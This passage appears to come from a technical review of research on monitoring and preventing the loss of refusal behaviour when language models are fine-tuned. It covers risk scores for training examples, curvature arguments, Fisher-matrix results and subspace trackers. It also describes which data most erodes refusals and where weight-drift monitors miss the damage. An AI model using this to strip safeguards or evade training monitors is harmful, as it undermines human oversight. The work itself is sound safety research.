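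*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports runs in which harmful compliance rose early and then partly fell back, like those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

### No tracked run kept its safety

A proper control would be a run that lasts as long and learns as much but leaves refusals intact. All the runs that Wang and colleagues tracked lost safety, so none can serve as this control. The smallest loss was in Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 3,000 Alpaca examples, which ended only about a point below its starting score. Its danger projection still reached about 8, so an alarm set at 6.0 would have stopped a run that did little harm.

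Without controls, the correlation between drift and safety loss is hard to interpret. The number of steps, the distance from the starting weights and the model's skill at its task also increase during a typical run, and any of them would correlate with falling safety. The experiments show that the danger projection rises when safety falls, but they can't provide a false alarm rate because they don't show whether the projection stays low when the model stays safe.

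In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on low-risk examples and got an ASR below 1%, but they report only how those models behaved, not how far their weights drifted along the danger directions. Measuring that drift would have provided the missing comparison with fairly little extra work. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) uses a design better suited to this problem, with 38 adapters that include healthy baselines.

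Measuring only the size of the drift would not be enough to detect the loss of safety behavior, judging by a result on activations in *Safety Anchor* (2026). A harmful run with a tight limit on distance moved the model's internal representations less than ordinary benign training did, but still restored dangerous capabilities.

### A risk score for each training example

If drift toward the harmful copies weakens refusals, the examples that push hardest in that direction should do the most damage. Wang and colleagues therefore score each example z by the update that one training step on it would cause. In each module m (one adapted weight matrix), this step changes the weights by ΔWₘ(z). They scale each module's update to length 1, project it onto the danger and safety directions for that module, and add up the differences:

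score(z) = Σₘ ⟨ΔWₘ(z)/‖ΔWₘ(z)‖, V̂_danger,m − V̂_safety,m⟩

To test the score, they ranked the examples in a dataset and drew five groups of 1,000, from the highest risk to the lowest. They then fine-tuned a separate model on each group. With the BeaverTails danger direction, the ASR was:

| Model and data | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
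| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The two danger directions give 12 settings in total, and the ASR fell steadily from the first group to the last in 10 of them. A random ordering of five groups would produce a steady decline only once in 120 times, so the score contains information about risk. The ranking was a little less reliable on AdvBench, where the ASR fell steadily in 9 of the 12 settings. The third group for Qwen3-8B on Alpaca had an ASR of 18.7% on the main test but 76.0% on AdvBench.

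The average gap between the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups was 49.9 points. A reward model that scored each example from its text alone had an average gap of 43.8 points, but it put the groups in the right order in only one of six settings. The gradient methods of He and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues had average gaps of 6 to 7 points. However, both teams designed their methods to find the most damaging examples rather than rank a whole dataset.

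The result of 10 out of 12 is probably optimistic because of how Wang and colleagues chose the weights at which to calculate the updates. For the danger term, they ran a pilot fine-tuning and looked for checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) where the safety score fell most per unit of drift. In three of the 12 settings, by their own labels, they used the third or fourth checkpoint because the top one gave scores that didn't predict the damage consistently. Someone with a new dataset couldn't make that choice without running the fine-tuning experiments that the score is meant to replace. The choice matters because a less sensitive starting point reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B on Dolly from 68.72 to 37.27 points.

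Scaling each module's update to length 1 mattered even more. Without it, the gap in the same setting fell to 12.54 points and the groups were no longer in the right order, because short answers have large gradients. Much of their loss comes from the first token, which is hard to predict in any answer, and from the end, which is hard to predict in very short ones. The highest-risk group in the unscaled ranking had answers averaging only 12 tokens. But short answers are not especially dangerous. When the researchers ranked examples by length, the group with the shortest answers, averaging 3 tokens, gave an ASR of 1.82%.

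Suppose one training example causes an update of length 10 with a cosine of 0.02 to the danger direction, and another causes an update of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1. The raw projections are 0.2 and 0.1, so the first example looks riskier, although the second update is more closely aligned with the danger direction. A monitor that adds up raw updates could have the same problem, because a few examples or modules with large gradients might dominate the total.

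The danger direction alone gave a gap of 64.54 points, while the safety direction alone gave 20.91. This difference is consistent with the safety projection staying flat during training.

Scores from one model also worked for others. When scores from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were used to rank Alpaca examples for Qwen3-8B, the ASR was 42.6% for the top group and 1.6% for the bottom group. When scores from Qwen3-8B were used to rank Dolly examples for the 32-billion-parameter version, the ASR ranged from 28.9% to 2.0%. Since the weights of a Llama model and a Qwen model don't share coordinates, the scores must reflect something about the examples themselves. This is useful for screening data, but it is not evidence that the same weight direction is dangerous in every model.

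The score also doesn't predict how much damage a run will do. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on its highest-risk Dolly group gave an ASR of 71.3% at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ but only 13.9% at 10⁻⁵. A monitor would have to combine the direction of the updates with how far the weights have moved.

### Sudden turns and gradual changes

One might hope to do without a reference direction by looking for an abrupt turn in the path of the weights. Turner and colleagues (2025) had reported such a turn at the onset of emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They saved the LoRA weights every five steps and computed

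cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

where vₜ is an adapter vector at step t. The result is −1 if the path is straight and 1 if it doubles back on itself.

A spike appeared near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in the later phases. The parameters' path kept turning back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. This is a good reason not to build a detector on turns alone. Projections onto a reference direction could still work, because they measure where the weights are going rather than how sharply they turn.

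Activations may follow behavior more closely than weights do. *RefusalGuard* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, and the activations for harmful prompts moved away from the original refusal subspace roughly in step with the rise in ASR. They showed no obvious lag like the one in Qwen3-8B's weights, though harmful training is so fast that a lag would be hard to detect.

The activation direction for refusal can change during training. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, estimated it at successive checkpoints as the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Over ten epochs of benign fine-tuning, it drifted steadily from its initial value in all three models they tested, with the largest shift in the first epoch. They then added a penalty that kept the activations' projections onto the original direction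 close to their starting values. A mild penalty reduced both the drift and the harm without hurting task performance, while a stronger one made the models safer but worse at the task. This is evidence that these activation changes help cause the loss of safety. Because of the drift, an activation monitor with a fixed reference direction may become outdated early in the run.

### A reversion direction in activations

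*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) explains such drift much as the rebound account does, as a return toward behavior the model learned in large early phases of training. Poppi and Lukas use the training history to construct a reversion direction in activation space that points toward a stand-in for that earlier state.

The cosine between the change in activations and this direction was 0.429 after one update and 0.647 by step 20, so the direction's share of the energy (the squared cosine) rose from 18% to 42%. A signal this strong after one step would give a monitor far more time than one that depends on drift slowly accumulating in the weights.

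Poppi and Lukas compared the cosines with an isotropic null distribution, which assumes random directions spread evenly over the whole activation space. All 24 measurements exceeded its 99th percentile, but this null is easy to exceed for activations, as it is for weights. A harder test would compare runs that lost safety with runs that kept it. If both quickly moved along the reversion direction, the early signal would do little to distinguish them.

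The blocking experiment is stronger evidence. Poppi and Lukas prevented movement along the reversion direction during training, which reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss in task performance. Blocking also changed the cosine at step 100 from 0.648 to −0.211. Removing the movement alone should have left the cosine near zero, so the intervention apparently pushed the activations somewhat in the opposite direction.

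The researchers claim only that the reversion direction partly explains and controls the early loss of safety in their own experiments. They don't claim that it is the only safety direction, or that they have directly observed the earlier state it is supposed to point toward.

### Recovery without reversal

If a model's behavior returns to an earlier state, its weights need not do the same. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this by removing refusals with a known edit and then fine-tuning the edited models. They estimated a refusal direction d from the activations of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the Llama models, they changed each matrix that writes into the residual stream to

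W′ = W − ddᵀW

so that it could no longer write along d. They used a weaker version of the edit in the other two models. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

They then fully fine-tuned the models on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, an ordinary instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The refusal rate went back up to 61%. To check whether the weights had also gone back, they computed

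reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where E is the change that the edit made and U is the change from fine-tuning. Reversal is 0 if fine-tuning leaves the edit in place and 1 if it cancels the edit completely. Across 20 runs, which included other training and an unrelated edit for shorter answers, the maximum was 0.79%.

For example, suppose a matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and d is the first output axis, so the edit sets the first row to zero. If fine-tuning changes that row to (0.01, 1), the layer can write along d again, but in response to the second input instead of the first. The reversal is only 0.02/4, or 0.5%. Glass and colleagues did not trace the mechanism, so it is unknown whether the real models recovered this way. They measured only the attention output and MLP output matrices, so other matrices may have contributed.

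The figure of 0.79% is low partly because the updates were small. In the runs where refusals returned, the updates along d were on average only about 2% as large as the original weights along d, so they could have reversed only about 2% of a complete edit even if they had pointed exactly toward the original weights. The cosine between the update along d and the original weights along d is more informative because it doesn't depend on the update's size. In the six runs with the complete edit, it averaged 0.071, so the updates along d were almost at right angles to the direction that would have reversed the edit.

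Glass and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how much the weights recovered and how much behavior recovered (r = 0.23), and they suggest that the two are largely independent. Twenty runs are too few to establish that, since the true correlation could plausibly be anything from weakly negative to fairly strongly positive. Behavior recovered most in the run with the largest reversal.

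Even so, the result is a serious problem for a monitor that tracks a single known direction. An alarm set at 5% reversal would have missed every recovery, even though E is as well understood as a reference can be, since the researchers made the edit themselves and confirmed that it removed refusals.

Measuring movement along d without regard to sign would have caused a different error. In every condition, fine-tuning moved the weights more along d than along random directions. For the refusal edit, the ratio of these movements was 2.5 after training on OpenOrca, when refusals returned, and 4.1 after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), when the refusal rate stayed at 7%. A monitor that used this ratio would have given a stronger signal for the models whose behavior hardly changed. The absolute movement was larger in the OpenOrca runs, but the two kinds of training used different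 data and settings, so it may not reliably distinguish them.

The experiment examines how refusals return after an edit removes them, whereas a safety monitor has to detect their loss. The models could already refuse before the edit, and some of the training examples encouraged them to refuse again. The weights might follow a more predictable path when a model loses refusals. But the earlier finding that freezing safety-critical weights does not protect a model suggests that fine-tuning can bypass a known direction in this case too.

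These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues and of Poppi and Lukas. The danger directions come from whole training runs and cover every adapted module, so they include more of the ways a model can lose safety behavior than an edit based on one activation direction does. The reversion direction is a direction in activations, and many different weight changes can have the same effect on activations. If a monitor tracks a single weight direction, a high signed projection would be a good reason to pause training and test the model, but the model would still need testing if the projection were low.

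## Curvature, and why a fixed subspace can miss the drift

A low projection onto a reference direction is reassuring only if the weights keep moving in the direction they started. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can begin at right angles to every direction that matters for refusals and still curve into those directions later. The sensitive directions can also rotate as the weights change. A monitor that checked the gradient only once would miss a path that curves, and one that never updated its subspace could miss damage along directions that have rotated.

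### How a harmless start can turn harmful

Springer and colleagues start from the earlier formula, in which a small drift Δθ reduces safety by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The d leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix F at the starting weights are the directions in which safe answers are most sensitive to drift. Let M be their span and P the projection onto M.

A random update would barely affect refusals, though real updates have more structure. The average effect of a random update of length η is η²/(2n) times the sum of the eigenvalues of F, where n is the number of weights. For an update of length 1 in a model with 8 billion weights and eigenvalues that add up to 1,000, this is about 0.00000006.

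In the simplest case, the first gradient already has a sizable component in M. The drift inside M then grows in proportion to training time t, and the damage grows with t². If the first gradient has almost no component in M, the outcome depends on how the gradient changes along the way. For gradient descent in very small steps,

θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −tg + (t²/2)Hg

Here g is the first gradient, t is the learning rate times the number of steps, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The term −tg moves the weights in a straight line. The term with Hg bends the path, and it can point into M even when g doesn't.

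Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and only y affects refusals. The fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.1xy, and both weights start at zero. The first gradient is (−1, 0), so training initially moves only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the loss, so y starts to grow, reaching about 0.05t² after training time t. If the sensitivity along y is 100, the damage is ½ × 100 × y², so doubling the training time from t = 1 to t = 2 increases the damage 16-fold, from 0.125 to 2.

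### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues turn this into a theorem about models that meet three requirements, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d leading eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first gradient has almost no component in M, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
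3. Curvature coupling: the bend in the path points into M, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ.

The factor F^½ multiplies each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that movement counts for more where the model is more sensitive. Under these conditions, and for small t,

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ₀)‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − εt − (terms of order t³)

The damage is at least about half the square of the left side, so once the t² term dominates, this lower bound grows with the fourth power of training time.

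If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.002, and we ignore the higher-order terms, the lower bound on the weighted drift is zero or negative up to t = 10, so it gives no information. The bound is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 at t = 20 and 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 at t = 40. Over that doubling of t, the lower bound on the damage rises 36-fold, from 0.02 to 0.72. With further doublings of t, the factor falls toward 16 because the εt term matters less.

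Springer and colleagues use the fourth-power law to explain the rapid collapse of safety. It fits a late collapse better than an immediate one, because t⁴ grows very slowly at first. Halfway through a run, the damage would be only 6% of its final value, compared with 25% under a t² law, and behavioral tests at that point could easily miss it.

### Weak points in the argument

The bound requires t to be large enough for the t² term to dominate but small enough for the approximation to hold, and nothing guarantees that such a period exists. The main theorem also leaves out a factor that appears in the appendix, where εt is multiplied by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of F. If that eigenvalue is 100, the bound in the example stays at or below zero until t = 100 instead of t = 10.

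The step to the fourth power has a more serious gap. The quadratic formula for damage has an error of order t³, which for small t is larger than t⁴. The printed proof subtracts this error and then drops it. The argument can probably be fixed when the first step leaves the probabilities of safe answers exactly unchanged, because the t³ term then vanishes as well. But the condition only requires the first gradient's component in M to be small.

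The theory also assumes that the starting model is optimal at the safety task. The appendix uses a weaker assumption, that every small drift does at least as much damage as the quadratic formula predicts, apart from a cubic error. This still rules out models that a small step could make noticeably safer. Real models often have room to improve. Guo and colleagues reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 0% by training it on 256 more safety examples. In such a model, movement along a sensitive direction can make the model safer or less safe depending on its sign, and a path that bends into M may bend in either direction.

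In a later abstract, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), including Springer, are more careful than the earlier paper, which called the fragility of alignment an intrinsic property of gradient descent. They describe the three properties as sufficient for degradation and conclude that fixed protection "can fail". The abstract is listed under the unrelated title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*.

### Curved paths and rotating subspaces

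The theorem concerns drift into the subspace M computed at the start. A monitor that kept projecting the drift onto this same subspace would therefore detect the bend. In the two-weight example, it would read 0.05 at t = 1 and 0.2 at t = 2.

Springer and colleagues also argue that defenses based on a fixed projection, such as GuardSpace, protect a model only temporarily because the training path bends back into M. Their main theorem doesn't support this. If a defense removes the component in M from every gradient, plain gradient descent can never enter M, however the loss curves. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar projection, computed once from the aligned model's activations and applied to every weight update.

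A fixed subspace fails if the sensitive directions rotate. Suppose the most sensitive direction starts as the first axis, with an eigenvalue of 100, and training rotates it by 30 degrees toward the second axis. A further step of 0.1 along the second axis has a projection of 0.05 onto the new direction, so the damage is ½ × 100 × 0.05² = 0.125. The monitor reads zero for this step because the step's projection onto the original direction is zero.

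The appendix limits how fast this can happen. If P(θ) is the projection onto the sensitive subspace at weights θ, then

‖P(θ) − P(θ₀)‖ ≤ 2L‖θ − θ₀‖/Λ

L measures how quickly F changes as the weights move, and Λ is the gap between the last eigenvalue inside the subspace and the first one outside it. The left side is the sine of the largest angle between the old subspace and the new one. With L = 5, Λ = 50 and a drift of length 0.1, the sine is at most 0.02, which is an angle of about one degree. With the same L and drift but Λ = 1, the limit is 1, which allows any rotation. A subspace is therefore safer to reuse if it ends at a clear drop in the spectrum than if it ends where the eigenvalues decrease gradually.

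This is only an upper limit, and Springer and colleagues did not measure how much the subspace rotates in a real model.

### The Overlap Score

Their experiments test a simpler prediction, that updates with more weight in the sensitive directions do more damage. For each matrix, they compute

Overlap Score = vᵀFv

Here v is the finished update ΔW and F is the Fisher matrix of the gradients on safe answers, both compressed to 4,096 dimensions by the random projection described earlier. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the harmfulness of the responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5:

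| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
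| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, the two kinds of bad advice had Overlap Scores similar to those of the harmful answers, while the ordinary datasets scored much lower. The Alpaca examples selected with He and colleagues' gradient method did about as much damage as the bad advice, but their score didn't clearly stand out from those of the ordinary data. A monitor would be most useful for this kind of data, since a person reading it would find nothing wrong.

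Math problems may be a second case that the Overlap Score missed. In Qwen3-1.7B, they raised the harmfulness grade to 3.42, close to the 3.68 for the selected Alpaca examples. If their Overlap Score was as low as those of the other ordinary datasets, the score separated the datasets by category better than by the damage they did.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harm. A lack of variation can't explain this, because the Llama LoRA runs ranged from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new leading directions to the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that the curvature term matters more for LoRA. They tested neither idea. Since most fine-tuning with limited resources uses LoRA, this failure limits the score's practical value.

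The random projection may also hide weak signals. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/64 (0.016), so a real overlap much smaller than that would be indistinguishable from noise. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, but Springer and colleagues don't compare it with the squared length alone. That comparison would show how much the sensitive directions contribute.

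None of these experiments tests the fourth-power law. That would take Overlap Scores and safety losses from many points within a run, along with estimates of ε and γ. Wang and colleagues measured a lag between weight drift and behavior, but a t² law would fit that lag as well as a t⁴ law would.

### Collapse after 100 harmless examples

Guo and colleagues used the Fisher matrix to find where in the network the damage occurs. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which brought the ASR to 0% in all four cases. They then fully fine-tuned each of the four resulting models on 100 random Alpaca examples for 25 steps. Llama's ASR rose to 85.7% after the smaller amount of safety training and 59.6% after the larger. Qwen's rose to 72.4% and 67.5%, respectively.

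They describe the loss of other abilities as mild, which is more accurate for Qwen than for Llama. In the versions with 256 safety examples, MMLU accuracy fell from 74.0% to 70.9% for Qwen but from 66.5% to 52.5% for Llama, so much of the damage to Llama was not specific to refusals.

Guo and colleagues also report that safety collapsed to a comparable degree whether the examples were random or had gradients in high or low conflict with safety, but they give figures only for random and low-conflict examples. When they selected examples by the cosine with a harmful gradient, as described earlier, the results for these two groups differed more than "comparable" suggests. The gap was narrower with Guan and colleagues' selection method, where ASR was 62% to 71% for low-conflict examples and 63% to 83% for random ones.

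The Fisher matrix was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. The difference was largest in the second-to-last layer, where the largest eigenvalue made up 71.8% of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for refusals and 22.3% for science. But the estimated ranks were similar, at 8 for refusals and 11 for science.

Extra safety training reduced the largest eigenvalue, which Guo and colleagues call sharpness, by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the MLP block's output back into the residual stream. In a model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the corresponding sharpness for science answers only 1.2-fold.

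### Is safety sharp or flat?

Springer and colleagues describe alignment as concentrated in a few directions of sharp curvature, while Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes the curvature flatter. These can both be true, because a few eigenvalues can dominate the spectrum even when all of them are small. For example, if safety training changes the eigenvalues from 100 and 1 to 1 and 0.01, the leading direction still holds 99% of the total, but the curvature in each direction is 100 times lower.

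The flattening is still a problem for predicting damage from the initial curvature. If the eigenvalues are 100 times smaller, the weights should be able to move ten times as far before causing the same damage. Yet Llama with 256 extra safety examples ended at an ASR of 85.7%, while the original model, whose Fisher matrix was much sharper, ended at 75.4%. Ranking the two models by their Fisher matrices before fine-tuning would have put them in the wrong order, unless the flatter model's weights moved much further.

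Part of the flattening may come from how both groups estimated the Fisher matrix. The true matrix averages over answers sampled from the model, but both groups used fixed answers, which gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the empirical Fisher is not an estimate of the true matrix and need not capture curvature at all.

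Suppose one weight controls the probability p of refusing, through a logistic function. The true Fisher value is p(1 − p), while the empirical value computed on refusals is (1 − p)². If safety training raises p from 90% to 99%, the true value falls about ninefold, from 0.09 to 0.0099, while the empirical value falls 100-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. Guo and colleagues took their 100 test refusals from the safety training data, so the model had probably already learned many of them, which alone would make their gradients small.

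The later rise in sharpness could have the same cause. In this example, a drop in p from 99% to 96.7% raises the empirical value about 11-fold. If so, the measurement would be a sensitive indicator of how likely the model is to give those refusals, which is useful for a monitor but weak evidence about geometry. However, a general drop in the probability of refusing doesn't easily explain why the last layer became sharper while the middle layers became flatter.

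### Do the safety representations survive?

Guo and colleagues propose that benign fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognize harmful requests but disrupts how that recognition leads to refusal. To test this, they decoded the activations at each layer, at the start of the model's response, into scores for possible next words. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended up higher.

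They then used activation patching, which copies the internal state at one layer from one model into another and runs the second model's remaining layers on it. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. A figure near 100% is expected, because a model computes its word scores directly from that state. The weaker effect of copying earlier states is more informative. If the damaged model's late layers still worked normally, an earlier state from the safe model should have been enough to produce a refusal.

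Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each response with "I'm sorry" reduced the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing the weights. Similarly, Zhang, He and colleagues found that after harmful fine-tuning, correcting the weights along the 20 leading directions of a safety gradient restored the original level of safety.

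Recovering refusals with only ten examples doesn't prove that anything survived fine-tuning. Refusing is easy to learn, and an apology makes a refusal more likely in almost any language model. A good control would be to give the same ten examples to a pretrained model that never had safety training. *RefusalGuard* also reports activation results that are evidence against survival, since ten harmful examples displaced the internal structure that produces refusals. Harmful and benign fine-tuning may differ in this respect.

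A late alarm does less harm when the model is easy to repair. Even if refusals have already failed when the alarm sounds, a short repair may be enough to restore them, and the user can keep most of what the model learned.

### When to update the subspace

*SafeAnchor*, by a separate team (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), provides the best available measurement of the harm from keeping the subspace fixed. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, then law, then code, and removed most of each gradient's component in a Fisher-based safety subspace. About eight eigenvectors per layer accounted for 90% of the eigenvalue total, while random training data gave an almost flat spectrum. After each subject, they recomputed the subspace and merged it with the old one.

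The safety score, which combines refusals with tests of truthfulness and bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA, to 85.2 with the full method, and to 80.1 with the subspace fixed. With a fixed subspace, the method kept about 88% of its benefit over some 2,800 training steps, although its other parts, such as a penalty for changing the model's answers to safety prompts, may have compensated for the outdated subspace.

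The five points gained from updating the subspace may not come from rotation. Merging old and new subspaces can also improve the result by protecting more directions in total. *SafeAnchor* also defines its directions in the LoRA matrices A and B, not the full weights. If B starts at zero, as is standard, the gradient for A is zero too, so the first subspace can't contain any directions in A. That subspace would be incomplete within a few steps even if the sensitive directions in the full weights didn't change.

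*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* provides some evidence that the geometry is stable. Across harmful examples, the losses before and after fine-tuning had correlations of 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 for specialized data such as code and medical questions. The researchers also mapped the loss of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a grid spanned by two weight directions. The shape of the map changed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. But they appear to have computed the two directions separately for each model. If so, the maps would still look alike even if the directions had rotated with the sensitive subspace.

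A monitor should probably update its subspace according to how far the weights have moved, since the limit on rotation depends on that distance rather than the number of steps. A schedule based on steps could easily be too slow. *SafeAnchor* updated about every 940 steps, while the Llama models in the 100-example experiment lost their refusals within 25 steps. LoRA gives a monitor more time. The Llama model that reached an ASR of 85.7% with full fine-tuning reached 24.5% with LoRA on the same number of examples, and 58.8% with LoRA on 5,000 examples.

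Each update in *SafeAnchor* took about 12 minutes on two A100 processors, and the three updates together took 8% of the total running time. Updating is therefore practical a few times per run but not every few steps. Keeping the old directions and the original refusals when updating is also sensible, because if a model has already begun to comply, a true Fisher matrix computed from its current answers would describe what keeps it complying.

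### Which layers to watch

The results of Guo and colleagues suggest watching the last few MLP output matrices. Springer and colleagues instead found the most overlap between updates and sensitive directions in the query and key matrices of the attention layers. They used different, smaller models, so the pattern may depend on the model.

Drift measurements have to cover every matrix that training changes, not only the late MLP matrices. The *SafeAnchor* experiments trained adapters on the attention matrices alone, and ordinary LoRA still cut the safety score by more than half. The MLP weights never changed, so a monitor of MLP updates would have read zero throughout. The sharpness of refusals in the last layers is a separate measurement. It requires only gradients, so a monitor can take it even where the weights are frozen.

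### What the first gradient leaves out

A gradient check at step zero measures only the straight-line part of the path. It can detect data that pushes directly against refusals, but it doesn't measure the curvature term Hg, later rotation of the subspace, or the effect of training examples not yet seen. Any of these could explain why the low-conflict examples still did so much damage, though nobody has shown that curvature was the reason.

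The gradient's overlap with the leading directions also changes in ordinary training unrelated to safety. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* analyzes a simple quadratic loss, where the gradient's overlap with the loss's sharpest directions rises during training and then stabilizes. Whether the overlap rises or falls at a given step can depend on the step size. Two runs with the same first gradient but different learning rates could therefore diverge in a way that no initial check would predict.

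Springer and colleagues consider the curvature term too expensive to compute, but a monitor doesn't need the whole Hessian. It can compute the gradient twice on the same data, once at the starting weights and once after a small trial step of δ times the gradient, and use

Hg ≈ [g(θ₀) − g(θ₀ − δg)]/δ

In the example with two weights and δ = 0.1, the first gradient is (−1, 0), which has no y component. The trial step leads to (0.1, 0), where the gradient is (−1, −0.01). Subtracting the second gradient from the first and dividing by 0.1 gives (0, 0.1), which correctly predicts that y will grow by about 0.05t².

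The estimate requires computing one extra gradient. The difference between two nearby gradients is small, so noise could hide it if the monitor used different batches for the two gradients or stored the weights in 16-bit precision. The estimate also describes the path's curvature only near its start, and the optimizer Adam would bend the path differently from plain gradient descent. It would still be worth testing on LoRA runs, where the Overlap Score failed and Springer and colleagues suspect that the curvature term matters most.

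## Algorithms that track a moving subspace

*SafeAnchor*'s method of recomputing a safety subspace is too slow to run every few steps. Subspace trackers need much less computation. They keep a running estimate of the main directions in a stream of data and update it as new data arrives. Classical trackers summarize data that is too large to store, and since 2024 several optimizers have used trackers to save memory when training language models.

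A tracker applied to one weight matrix treats the n columns of the matrix's gradient G as separate vectors of length m. It stores k perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix U, and the aim is for UᵀG to retain as much of the gradient's energy as possible.

### Periodic decomposition

The simplest method is to decompose the gradient from time to time and reuse the result in between. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, use this to shrink the optimizer Adam, which stores two extra numbers for every weight. Every T steps, they compute the SVD of the current gradient and keep its r leading left singular vectors as the columns of P. Until the next decomposition, each step is

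R = PᵀG

W ← W − ηP·Adam(R)

up to a constant scale factor. Adam now works on an r × n matrix, so the extra storage falls from 2mn numbers to mr + 2nr. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix with r = 128, that is a 21-fold saving. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, on eight language tasks, four directions per matrix were enough for an average score of 85.89, compared with 86.28 for full fine-tuning.

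They usually set T to 200 and report that values from 50 to 1,000 make little difference to training, but the choice would make a large difference to a monitor. If the gradients change direction just after a decomposition, the basis stays outdated for up to T steps. The Llama models that lost their refusals within 25 steps could have done so between two decompositions. The new basis, computed from a single batch of data, then completely replaces the old one.

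### Oja's rule and incremental SVD

Erkki Oja's rule, from 1982, adjusts the basis with every new vector. For one direction u and a new vector x, it is

u ← u + ηx(xᵀu)

after which u is rescaled to length 1. This turns u toward x, or toward −x if the two point in opposite ways. For k directions and a whole gradient, the rule becomes

U ← orth(U + ηGGᵀU)

where "orth" makes the columns perpendicular unit vectors again. A small η averages out the noise in the gradients but makes the basis slow to turn.

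Suppose the tracker has settled near the first of two axes, at u = (1, 0.01), and every new gradient x is (0, 1). With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the second component by 1.1 relative to the first, so the second takes 49 steps to become as large as the first. If u were exactly (1, 0), xᵀu would be zero and u would never move, although noise normally prevents this.

Incremental SVD, in the version Matthew Brand published in 2002, reacts faster because it also uses the part of each new vector x that lies outside the subspace. The tracker stores the singular values Σ along with the basis U. It computes the coordinates p = Uᵀx and the residual r = x − Up, then takes the SVD of a (k + 1) × (k + 1) matrix with Σ in the upper left, p in the upper right, ‖r‖ in the lower right and zeros elsewhere. This gives the rotation that combines the old basis with the new direction r/‖r‖. Of the resulting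 k + 1 directions, the tracker drops the one with the smallest singular value. Multiplying Σ by a number slightly below 1 before each update gradually reduces the influence of older data.

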